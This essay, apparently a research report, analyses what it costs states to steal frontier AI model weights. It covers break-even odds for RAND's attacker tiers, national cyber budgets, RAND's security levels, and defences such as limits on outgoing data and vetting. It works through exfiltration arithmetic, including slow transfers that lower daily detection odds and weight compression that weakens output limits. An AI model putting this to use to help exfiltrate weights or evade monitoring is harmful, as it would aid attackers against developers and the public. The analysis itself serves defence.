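The threshold is the same for a thief who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, an OC4 theft costs $100 million on average, so it is worthwhile if the stolen model would replace more than $100 million of spending. The chance may fall once the company has noticed an attempt.

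The next table applies the formula to the ceilings of the three upper tiers and to four building costs from the previous section:

| Cost of the attempt | Z.ai's R&D compute, July 2024 to June 2025 ($216 million) | OpenAI's final training runs, spring 2024 to spring 2025 ($480 million) | OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 ($5 billion) | Anthropic's training, research and internal use, yearly rate in early 2026 ($12 billion) |
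|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3: $1 million | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.008% |
| OC4: $10 million | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| OC5: $1 billion | 463% | 208% | 20% | 8.3% |

An OC4 operation that could replace all of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024 would be worth trying if it had at least a 1 in 500 chance of success. An OC5 operation at its full budget would need at least a 1 in 5 chance. A break-even chance above 100 per cent means that the attempt would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. A top-priority theft could cost more than four times what Z.ai, which is behind the frontier, spent on R&D compute in a year.

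The left-hand columns are close to the comparison available when RAND published its tiers. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Against $200 million, an OC4 attempt breaks even at 5 per cent and a full OC5 attempt at 500 per cent. Companies now spend far more on development, while the tiers' budget ceilings are fixed by definition. The percentages fall towards the right of the table because the models cost more to develop, so they don't show that theft has become cheaper.

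These percentages apply only if the theft replaces the whole sum at the head of the column, which it usually won't. If one stolen model replaced only a fifth of OpenAI's $5 billion, the saving would be $1 billion. The OC4 threshold would then rise from 0.2 to 1 per cent, and the OC5 threshold from 20 to 100 per cent.

A theft that uses the full OC5 budget can therefore save money only if it replaces more than $1 billion of spending. A follower that already knew every technique would have to spend at least roughly that much on computing to match a whole year of Anthropic's releases. For such a follower, stealing just one of those models at the full OC5 budget would probably be a bad bargain, though an OC4 theft could still be a very good one.

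Using full cost instead of marginal cost matters much more for cheap models than for expensive ones. At $30 million, the estimate above for a properly paid OC4 team, the break-even probability is still only 0.6 per cent against $5 billion, but it is 14 per cent against Z.ai's $216 million.

To decide whether an attempt is worthwhile, a state also needs to know its chance of success, and nobody outside the agencies has a good estimate. Valeriano thinks researchers could work out these probabilities from databases of known breaches and from wargames. Slayton is sceptical, because many breaches never become public and every target is different. In 2015 she asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's annual cyber defence exercise how many attempts it took to break in. He said they did not collect that information, and that the exercise was too artificial to be a good source of it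 anyway.

The RAND scores are a rough substitute. The 8 per cent chance of completing five moderately difficult steps is above the OC4 threshold in every column of the table, and the 33 per cent chance for five easier steps is enough even for OC5 against $5 billion. But those are chances against an average company with ordinary security. The thresholds are useful mainly because they show how far the odds could fall before the theft stopped making financial sense, and for OC4 against a leading developer's spending, they could fall very far.

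States may also attempt a theft that fails this test. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, and concludes that the cost of Stuxnet was probably not their main concern. A state that wanted a model badly enough for military reasons might accept a break-even probability above 100 per cent, especially if it could not build the model at any price.

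### Whether AI makes theft cheaper

Skilled labour was the largest cost for both sides in Slayton's analysis of Stuxnet, so AI systems that can do some of a hacker's work could make an operation cheaper. Criminals have already started using them this way, as in the case Symantec caught with its decoy server.

Cheaper attacks don't necessarily give attackers an advantage, because defenders can use the same technology. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects arguments in both directions and does not conclude which side will gain more. It also finds that scholars have not reached a consensus on who has the advantage without AI, though they lean towards the attacker.

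Slayton's policy brief, written well before today's AI systems, helps explain why AI could favour either attackers or defenders. She imagines both sides racing to find the same randomly scattered flaws, attackers to exploit them and defenders to fix them. An AI system that finds flaws faster helps both. Defenders have complete access to their own systems and can search them before attackers get a chance. But they have to find and fix nearly every flaw, while an attacker may need only one that they missed. Slayton thinks most failures of defence have been failures of management, and a company that is slow to install fixes won't gain much from an AI system that finds more things to fix.

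AI would affect some methods more than others. Nevo and colleagues marked seven of their 38 attack vectors as liable to change very rapidly. Five of these concern AI systems themselves, and the other two are guessing passwords and tricking people into giving access. They did not mark bribery, placing an agent in the company or breaking into a building, all of which depend on people being in the right place.

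A lower cost would make little difference to a state that can already carry out OC4 operations. If AI halved the cost to $5 million, the break-even probability against $5 billion would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, and it is hard to imagine a state refusing the first bet but accepting the second. AI's help with hacking would matter more to weaker attackers. If it let ten people do the hacking of a hundred, an OC3 group might attempt intrusions that used to require an OC4 operation, although it would still lack a state's legal cover and ability to intercept communications.

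If a successful theft would replace $5 billion of spending, defenders who made a $10 million OC4 attempt ten times as expensive would raise its break-even chance of success to only 2 per cent. To make the attempt lose money on average at its original cost, they would have to reduce its chance of success to below one in 500.

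## What capable cyber agencies can afford

Spending $10 million on an OC4 operation to steal a model that cost billions is a good bet, but only for a state with an agency that can carry it out. In 2024, RAND collected a few figures to show how large such agencies are. It put American military cyber operations in 2020 at $3.7 billion or more, plus $2.6 billion for training, and North Korea's yearly spending at an alleged $400 million to $800 million. It also read a remark by the director of the FBI as implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Only the $3.7 billion figure is backed by an official document, and even that figure needs some correction.

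### The United States

American companies build most of the frontier models, so the United States has little reason to steal one. Its cyber budget is still the best guide to what a capable agency can afford, because the other cyber powers publish much less.

RAND took both American figures from C4ISRNet (2019), a defence trade publication reporting on a budget the White House had just sent to Congress. The $3.7 billion was therefore a request, not money the Pentagon had received or spent. C4ISRNet described it as money for offensive operations, but the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Proposal* (2019) says it was for "offensive and defensive cyberspace operations".

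The $2.6 billion for training is probably a mistake, at least if it is added to the cyber total. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY20 Budget*, the official overview of the request, divides the $9.6 billion cyber total into $5.4 billion for protecting the department's own networks, $3.7 billion for operations and $0.5 billion for research. These three amounts make up the whole total, so they must already include any money for training. The two $2.6 billion items in the department's press release are for an aircraft carrier and hypersonic weapons.

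Of the $3.7 billion, $2 billion was for the Cyber Mission Force, the 133 teams that carry out operations for US Cyber Command. Of these, 68 defend military networks, 27 support combat commanders, 13 protect the country against serious cyberattacks, and 25 provide analysis and planning. If the money were split evenly, each team would get about $15 million a year, and the 65 teams that don't defend military networks would get about $1 billion in total.

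The requests have grown a lot since then. The figures for 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025), and those for 2027 come from MeriTalk, a government technology news site. American fiscal years start in October of the previous calendar year.

| Pentagon cyber requests, $ billion | 2020 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting networks and systems | 5.4 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
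| Cyber operations | 3.7 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Research and development | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 9.6 | 15.1 | 20.5 |

The 2027 column may still change. Only three of the four responsible congressional committees had marked up the proposal by August, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026).

The operations row matters most here. Besides hacking, it covers training, defensive operations and the development of new capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. It seems to include a good deal of development, because HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support* lists a 2026 request of $903 million for one research programme, more than the $612 million in the research and development row. The operations row is therefore closer to a full cost than to a marginal one, since it covers tools as well as their use.

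Cyber Command's own budget has grown even faster, from roughly $610 million in 2019 (Pomerleau, 2019) to requests of $2.6 billion for 2026 and $4.1 billion for 2027. Some of this growth is probably money that used to pass through the army, navy and air force, because Congress has given the command control over more of its budget.

Stealing a company's files is espionage, and much of the American money for espionage is outside the cyber budget. The operations row includes some money for the National Security Agency (NSA), which does most of the country's electronic spying, but the NSA's full budget is secret. The Department of Defense's *FY 20 Military Intelligence Top-Line Budget* (2019) gives a request of $22.95 billion for military intelligence of every kind, and the department refused to publish anything further. RAND also cites a Washington Post report from 2013 on a secret intelligence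 budget of $52.6 billion. The $5.4 billion for operations in 2026 is probably less than the United States spends on all its hacking, and the intelligence totals are far more.

### China

The figure of 175,000 Chinese hackers is derived from then FBI director Christopher Wray's testimony to Congress in April 2023. He didn't give a total, but said that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of those staff worked only on China, according to The Record's *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*. The figure of 175,000 assumes that the FBI had 3,500 cyber staff. If it had 1,000, the same ratio would imply 50,000 hackers.

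Wray also didn't explain whom he counted as a hacker. The number could include contractors, trainees and soldiers who maintain networks, or only people who break into foreign systems. He was asking for money at the time, including for 192 more cyber positions, so he had a reason to choose a striking comparison. NTD's *Wray* quotes later testimony in which he repeated the same ratio and added that China had a bigger hacking programme than every other major nation combined. Wray had access to classified estimates and may well have been right that the programme is very large, but his ratio is too vague to produce a headcount.

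Three parts of the Chinese state do most of its hacking. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service, and much of its work is espionage against foreign governments and companies. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and takes an interest in dissidents, including those abroad. The People's Liberation Army concentrates on military targets and has had a separate Cyberspace Force since 2024. Their work overlaps, partly because all three buy from private contractors.

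The contractor i-Soon sold to both ministries. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes another firm, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, which worked for the intelligence ministry and the army. Its hacking group, which the FBI calls QTFY, was active from May 2018 until June 2026, when it tried and failed to get into an American election system. The group had earlier broken into the National Institutes of Health and laboratories of the US Department of Energy. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two of its tools, one that scanned large numbers of systems and one that relayed traffic through other machines.

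The two tools show what a contractor can add. A ministry could build its own scanner, but a firm with several customers can spread the cost of one scanner over all their operations. The ministry can then save its own specialists for work it doesn't want to give to outsiders. A contractor that does this for eight years also gains experience that a newly hired team would lack.

The same arrangement makes Chinese spending very hard to add up. The Chinese government publishes a total for defence but no figure for cyber operations. Many separate offices pay the contractors, and not all of that money is for hacking. Quite possibly, nobody in the government knows the total either.

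The headcounts do little to narrow estimates of China's cyber spending, as a rough calculation shows. If China had 50,000 hackers earning the low wages that many contractors pay, up to $12,000 a year, their annual pay would total at most $600 million. If it had 175,000 hackers at an average annual cost of $50,000 each, including equipment and management, the total would be $8.75 billion. Both sets of assumptions are defensible, but the second total is almost 15 times the first.

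Counts of attacks are also a poor guide to how many skilled people China has. Taiwan's National Security Bureau recorded 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, up from 2.4 million the year before, but a single scanner can make thousands of attempts unattended.

### North Korea, Russia, Britain and Israel

RAND's range of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea is based on a single estimate by Kim Heung-Kwang, a defector who used to teach computer science. In the BBC's 2015 article *North Korean hackers 'could kill', warns key defector*, he said the regime spent 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations and had around 6,000 trained military hackers. That range follows from his percentages only if the whole military budget was about $4 billion, which is uncertain.

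Kim had left North Korea in 2004. International Business Times' *North Korea Has Nearly 6,000 Trained Military Hackers That 'Could Kill' People* reports that he relied on contacts there who knew about its cyber forces. Together, his two estimates imply spending of $67,000 to $133,000 per hacker, at least five times the annual wage of many Chinese contractors. Equipment and training would account for some of that, but it still looks high for such a poor country. The budget estimate is also more than ten years old, so it can only suggest that North Korea spends hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions.

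RAND's list has no figures for Russia, Britain or Israel. Britain publishes a combined total for its three main intelligence agencies, which doesn't separate hacking from other work such as running agents abroad and counter-terrorism. Russia's two main civilian intelligence services and its military intelligence agency all have hackers, and their budgets are secret. Israel doesn't publish the budgets of Mossad or Unit 8200, its military signals intelligence unit.

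These countries' past operations show that they are capable, but not how much they can afford to spend. Israel was a partner in Stuxnet, but outsiders don't know how it split the cost with the United States. NotPetya, destructive software that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, caused more than $10 billion of damage, according to an estimate cited by RAND. The software spread by itself, so the damage could easily have been thousands of times what the attackers spent.

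### How many thefts would fit in the budget

RAND based its tiers on consultation with experts rather than on government accounts, so they are worth checking against those accounts. RAND credits the top cyber powers with more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A hundred would cost $1 billion at the ceiling of $10 million each, or $3 billion at $30 million each, the cost with a well-paid team.

An OC5 operation can also cost $1 billion, but it takes years. If it takes three, the yearly cost is about $333 million. The next table compares these sums with three annual budgets:

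| | US military cyber operations, 2026 request ($5.4 billion) | US Cyber Command only, 2026 request ($2.6 billion) | North Korea, highest alleged figure ($800 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One OC4 operation at $10 million | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| One OC5 operation spread over three years | 6% | 13% | 42% |
| One OC5 operation paid for in a single year, or 100 OC4 operations at $10 million | 19% | 38% | 125% |
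| 100 OC4 operations at $30 million | 56% | 115% | 375% |

The United States could pay for 100 OC4 operations a year on either assumption, though at $30 million each they would use more than half of its military budget for cyber operations. RAND's claim is therefore plausible for the United States, especially since the NSA has its own money. The claim also fits the only actual count RAND cites, which is 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011. If each had cost the OC4 maximum, the total would have been $2.3 billion, but many of the operations were probably much smaller.

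On these figures, North Korea could easily pay for one or several such operations, but not for 100 a year. An OC5 operation would take 42 to 83 per cent of its alleged cyber budget every year for three years, so it would have to give up most of its other hacking, including the cryptocurrency thefts that bring in money.

Leading AI companies now spend far more than any of these agencies. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while the Pentagon requested about $14.5 billion that fiscal year for all its cyber activities, most of them defensive. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion, nine times the American request for military cyber operations. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $7.7 billion the United States is seeking for those operations in all of 2027.

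Excluding the cost of serving customers, Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on computing in early 2026, more than twice the American agency's $5.4 billion budget. No cyber agency could build a frontier model out of its operations budget at that rate. An agency with a budget the size of the American one could pay for an OC4 attempt at the $10 million ceiling with less than one day's funding.

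### People, access and other targets

An agency with enough money may still not have enough skilled people. Running a hundred OC4 operations with a hundred people each would take 10,000 people for a year. North Korea's 6,000 hackers could staff at most 60, even if all of them were good enough and did nothing else.

Hiring more people is slow. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told Congress in 2026 that talent was the "linchpin" of cyber operations. MeriTalk reports that a congressman asked her why the budget didn't do more for Cyber Command's plan to deepen expertise in fields such as cloud security and AI. She replied that the plan put mastery ahead of numbers, and that she expected more from people with deeper skills and more time at the keyboard than from a larger force. She had a reason to say this because she was defending a budget, but her answer fits RAND's description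 of OC5 operations, which need dedicated teams who adapt their research to a single target.

Suppose an agency has ten people who understand the specialised hardware on which AI companies run their models. If the government doubles its budget, the agency will still have ten such people next year. It can hire twenty graduates, but the ten experts will then have to spend part of their time training them.

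A new organisation faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. Stassis (2026), in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*, reports on a study by two Washington think tanks, which estimated that setting up an independent American cyber service would take a year or more. The United States already has people and tools it could transfer to the new service. A country without them would presumably need much longer, whatever it spent.

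China's contractors ease the shortage somewhat, because a ministry can hire a trained team instead of creating one. It is less clear whether a ministry can hire a team skilled enough for a well-guarded target, since an ordinary second identity check helped to stop i-Soon, one of these contractors.

AI may also reduce the demand on specialists' time. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Cyber Command has asked for $138 million for AI in cyber operations, 2,660 per cent more than the year before. The planned uses listed by ExecutiveGov include mission planning, choosing targets and analysing malicious software, all of which now take up specialists' time. The percentage is so large because the earlier sum was only about $5 million, and $138 million is still just 3 per cent of the command's request for 2027. TeamT5, a security firm in Taiwan, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more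 than doubled their volume of attacks after handing some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. More attacks help a group that is looking for any weak target, but not necessarily one that is trying to break into a single well-defended company.

Money can't buy access quickly either. An agency that got into a widely used supplier five years ago may be able to reach an AI company through it next month, while one without such access may have to wait until a suitable flaw turns up or a recruited employee gets the right job. According to RAND, American agencies were already planning in 2011 to place millions of "implants", hidden software or devices that let an agency into other people's systems. They were paying for access to targets they had not yet chosen.

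The people and access needed to steal a model also have other uses. Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in 2026 that his forces were supporting operations in South America, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. Unless an agency has people to spare, it has to take them off other work, such as watching a rival's army, to target an AI company.

This can make a theft cost more than its budget. If an agency runs 100 OC4 operations a year and has no staff for another, it must drop one to steal a model, and it will choose the least valuable. If that operation would have been worth $40 million to the government, the theft costs $40 million, because the $10 million budget moves from one operation to the other. The break-even probability against OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 then rises from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, which is still very low.

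Diverting staff from other operations adds more to the cost of an OC5 theft. A thousand people for three years could have staffed 30 OC4 operations. At $40 million each, dropping these would cost the government $1.2 billion in lost intelligence and free only $300 million of the $1 billion that the theft needs. The total cost is then $1.9 billion, and the break-even probability for the same $5 billion payoff rises from 20 to 38 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because an agency that has to drop 30 operations would soon have to drop important ones.

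## How defences change the price of theft

Better security at an AI company can force a foreign agency to spend more of its budget on a theft. If the company can stop OC4 operations, for example, a thief needs an OC5 operation. Measured against the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, the break-even chance of success then rises from 0.2 per cent to as much as 20 per cent.

### Five security levels

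RAND describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop the category of attacker with the same number, and includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions | Security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Encrypted storage, login with more than a password, regular software updates | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every access, tests by outside specialists | Someone qualified on call at all times |
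| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few copies, restricted ways of using the weights, background checks, two independent layers of defence | Two dozen people or 5% of all employees, whichever is more |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep the weights encrypted, four independent layers | About 100 people or more |
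| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations (OC5) | Complete network isolation or tamper-proof hardware, armed guards, eight independent layers | No figure |

RAND defines its security levels more cautiously as the attackers get stronger. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if all the others have failed. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is 25 per cent, through four about 6 per cent, and through eight 0.4 per cent. If a successful theft would replace $5 billion of spending, four layers are enough to make a full-budget OC5 attempt lose money on average, but an OC4 attempt costs so little that it would still be worth making against eight. In practice, the OC5 team would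 have better odds at each layer. Layers are also rarely as independent as they look, since one administrator's account may get an attacker through several of them.

### What developers promise

Some developers commit to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. That commitment doesn't cover a standard operation by a leading cyber agency. Other developers have made no public commitments on security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

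Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps such a promise. RAND did not design its levels as a formal standard, and nobody awards an SL3 certificate. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS based partly on interviews with experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres, and found that most AI companies had no duty to report break-ins. In July 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations but falls well short of an inspection regime. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked the work that AI security most needs, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance.

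The little public evidence on whether developers meet the lower security levels is mixed. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights says the measures at those levels resemble good practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". But *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected this to become less common. A company that allows this practice doesn't meet SL2, however good the rest of its security is.

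### Fewer copies and fewer people

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the worst-guarded one. If a company keeps ten copies in different places, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of losing at least one is 40 per cent. With two copies, it is about 10 per cent. At SL3, RAND therefore recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed locations and requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve any new full copy.

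RAND also proposes limiting access to the weights. At SL3, at most 20 people could make copies and 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits how much data can leave. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits were far too high and wanted the total in the low tens. Others said such a reduction was unnecessary or impossible.

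Restricted interfaces reduce this conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to read the file. A customer, for example, sends a request as text and receives only the answer. This is harder to arrange for researchers, because much popular software for debugging models or studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights. RAND's approach would require the company to rebuild those tools or move the work to an isolated room.

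An interface gives little protection if the people who maintain it work for the thief. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. It also recommends that staff report worrying behaviour, citing a US Department of Defense report which found that people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

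*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It is the first draft of a standard from a task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. It sorts employees into five tiers of vetting and requires at least two people from the top tier to be present in the most sensitive areas and two people to approve critical operations on the weights. If a spy agency had a 20 per cent chance of recruiting any particular employee, its chance of recruiting a particular pair would be 4 per cent, provided that recruiting one did not make the other easier to recruit.

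### Keeping weights encrypted in use

Companies can easily encrypt weights in storage or in transit. But a chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and an attacker who controls the computer at that moment can read them.

Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of the processor, so an attacker who took over the rest of the machine would find only encrypted data. In the version RAND recommends, the sealed part creates and keeps the decryption key, runs only code that the company has checked and signed, and lets nothing out except the model's answers. According to Irregular, a security company that works with AI developers, the hardware can also prove to an outsider which code it is running.

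RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 the technology for AI chips was not ready for routine use and did not protect against physical tampering. Some of these gaps remained in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in a separate processor to isolate their memory, and that chip makers still don't promise protection against physical attacks. AI companies can't fix this alone. Security features take years to design into a chip, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its supplier well before then.

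### Limiting outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works even against an attacker who has got past every other defence. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). This defence suits model weights because the files are so large. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already uses such limits.

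Transferring a one-terabyte file out of the building takes 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second, but 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

The longer transfer gives the defenders more chances to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume for simplicity that the chance of detection is the same every day, which gives

> chance of escaping detection = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(number of days)

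If defenders had a 2 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, they would catch the 2.8-hour transfer only 0.2 per cent of the time, but the 116-day transfer about 90 per cent of the time. The transfer would have to last at least 308 days to push the thief's chance of success below 0.2 per cent, the OC4 break-even against $5 billion. Defenders would need to limit the transfer rate to about 38 kilobytes a second to make it take that long.

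The result depends heavily on how well the company monitors its network. If the daily chance of detection were 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the thief would complete the 116-day transfer 89 per cent of the time. Assuming a constant daily chance is a simplification, because an intruder who has gone unnoticed for three months may have learned what the defenders look for. RAND suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, though it notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

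RAND's suggested limits are strict enough to work even with poor monitoring. At SL4, hardware would restrict total output each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 per cent, so a complete copy would take 20 years. At SL3, the limit applies only to certain connections. One suggestion is to give each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, so one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte.

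Brown and colleagues also found that compression can make this defence considerably weaker. RAND had already advised companies to leave a wide margin by setting their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. That would lower the limit from 38 kilobytes a second to 3.8.

A limit that strict would restrict how many customers the company could serve. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 5,000 words. At about six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes, so a limit of 38 kilobytes a second could serve around 110,000 users, and a limit of 3.8 could serve only around 11,000. Images, speech and video would need much more data. The company could serve more people by opening more sites, each with its own limit, but it would have more copies of the model to guard.

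*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that companies compress their models' answers. Text compresses better than weights do, so a company could then set a tighter limit on outgoing data without cutting off customers. For the most capable models, the paper proposes a stricter arrangement in which a weaker model writes the full text and the stronger one only answers its questions in a few bits. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data in general. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm it and still not stop thieves.

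### Purpose-built data centres

A company that wanted SL5 protection would probably have to design its buildings around it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for facilities that only run trained models. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified.

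RAND thinks operators could build such centres today with proven technology. The centres would be less convenient to use, with limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. They protect a model only once it is inside, so the company would still have to guard the weights wherever it trained them.

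Thiergart and colleagues would also secure training by putting development on a network with no outside connections and keeping the weights in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility. Anything larger than the enclave's data limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. They admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and list it as an open question.

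The task force's main use case is a company that has nearly automated its own AI research. Such a company would get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from the internet. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. That means ordering special chips and designing buildings years before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

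### What strong security costs

There doesn't seem to be any published estimate of how much SL4 or SL5 would cost or how much they would slow research. RAND comes closest, with its staffing figures and a remark that a company at SL4 would spend a "nonnegligible portion" of its annual budget on information security.

Slower research could easily cost a company more than its security staff, on a rough calculation. A company with 5,000 employees would need a security team of 250 under RAND's 5 per cent rule. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $125 million a year, about 1 per cent of the $12 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on training, research and internal use in early 2026. If security rules made research 5 per cent less productive, a company spending that much would in effect waste $600 million a year. It might lose even more if a competitor released a better model first.

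Neither sum includes special hardware or new buildings, and the 5 per cent slowdown is only an illustration. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how costly the strictest measures would be, especially those that affect productivity, collaboration and company culture.

### Whether a company can manage alone

The same experts disagreed about what would stop a top-priority state operation. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

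RAND's 2026 design is compatible with its 2024 position, although it looks like a change of mind. The 2024 position concerned companies that keep their models online for customers and let researchers work on them. The 2026 design gives up much of that access. A company could therefore probably build a very secure facility on its own if it were willing to do much less with the model inside.

Staff are harder to secure. Thiergart and colleagues say their vetting system is the strongest that private companies can feasibly run, but leave open whether it is good enough without government involvement. They also list equipment that normally only governments and their contractors can get, such as NSA-certified encryption devices. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that companies lack the tools, legal powers and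 resources to counter states, and that intelligence agencies should find out who is targeting AI developers and warn those developers.

Gekker and colleagues likewise conclude that no single company can handle threats from states. Three of them work for Irregular, and their paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. That is a reason to be cautious about the advice to buy more testing and auditing, but it doesn't explain why RAND and the task force also expect companies to need government help.

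Government help would not guarantee security either. IAPS observes that foreign attackers frequently break into even high-security government systems. The government would mostly help by providing things a company can't buy, such as classified warnings and proper background investigations.

### Why a cheap defence may go unbought

Suppose a model cost $5 billion to develop, and spending $200 million a year on better security would reduce the chance of theft from 10 per cent a year to 2 per cent. After a theft, the company would still have the model and could go on selling it, so it wouldn't lose the $5 billion. If the theft cost it $1 billion in lost sales, the security would save it 8 per cent of $1 billion, or $80 million a year on average. That is less than the $200 million the security would cost, so the company would be better off accepting the risk.

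IAPS argues that private companies are likely to underinvest in security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach, which includes harm to national security and to competitors. If a breach cost others $9 billion, the same security would save the company and others $800 million a year in total, four times what it costs. The company would still not buy it, because $720 million of that would go to others.

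The argument depends on how much the company itself would lose from a theft. In this example, it would buy the security if that loss exceeded $2.5 billion, which is possible for a company whose sales depend on having the best model. Nobody has measured these losses, so the example shows how a company could underinvest in security, but not by how much.

Governments have acted on the same reasoning in other industries. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies and industry bodies had set them up in the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. For AI, Mitch and colleagues compare four options:

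| Approach | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Standards required by law | High | High |
| Standards for companies that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low |

Legal standards have the best chance of protecting models from theft by states, because they would apply to every developer of a high-risk model. They would also stop a careful company from falling behind a careless domestic competitor, though not a foreign one. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

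The government could also pay for protection that companies can't justify commercially, as Gekker and colleagues propose. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than $120 million a year would be enough to make the company buy the security, and would save the public an average of $720 million.

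## What stolen weights are worth to the thief

Stolen weights are valuable only to a state that can run them, has a use for them and cannot get an equally good model for free. Free models keep improving, so a stolen model can lose its advantage within months.

### Jet engines and weight files

Military history gives some reason to doubt that stolen technology helps much. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. A country needs absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and organisation to put acquired technology to use, and it now needs far more of it than it once did. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them may interfere with the others.

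Japan's experience illustrates the change. In 1905 its navy relied mostly on British-made warships, but by 1913 it had two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s, after decades of working with the United States on weapons, Japan developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16. A scholar quoted by the Gillis said the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

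The Gillis also argue that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it from experience and can't fully write it down. An engineer may know which of two designs will be easier to manufacture without being able to explain why, and stolen drawings don't include that knowledge. *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) quotes Mauro Gilli as saying that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and invested more than $20 billion in the past decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

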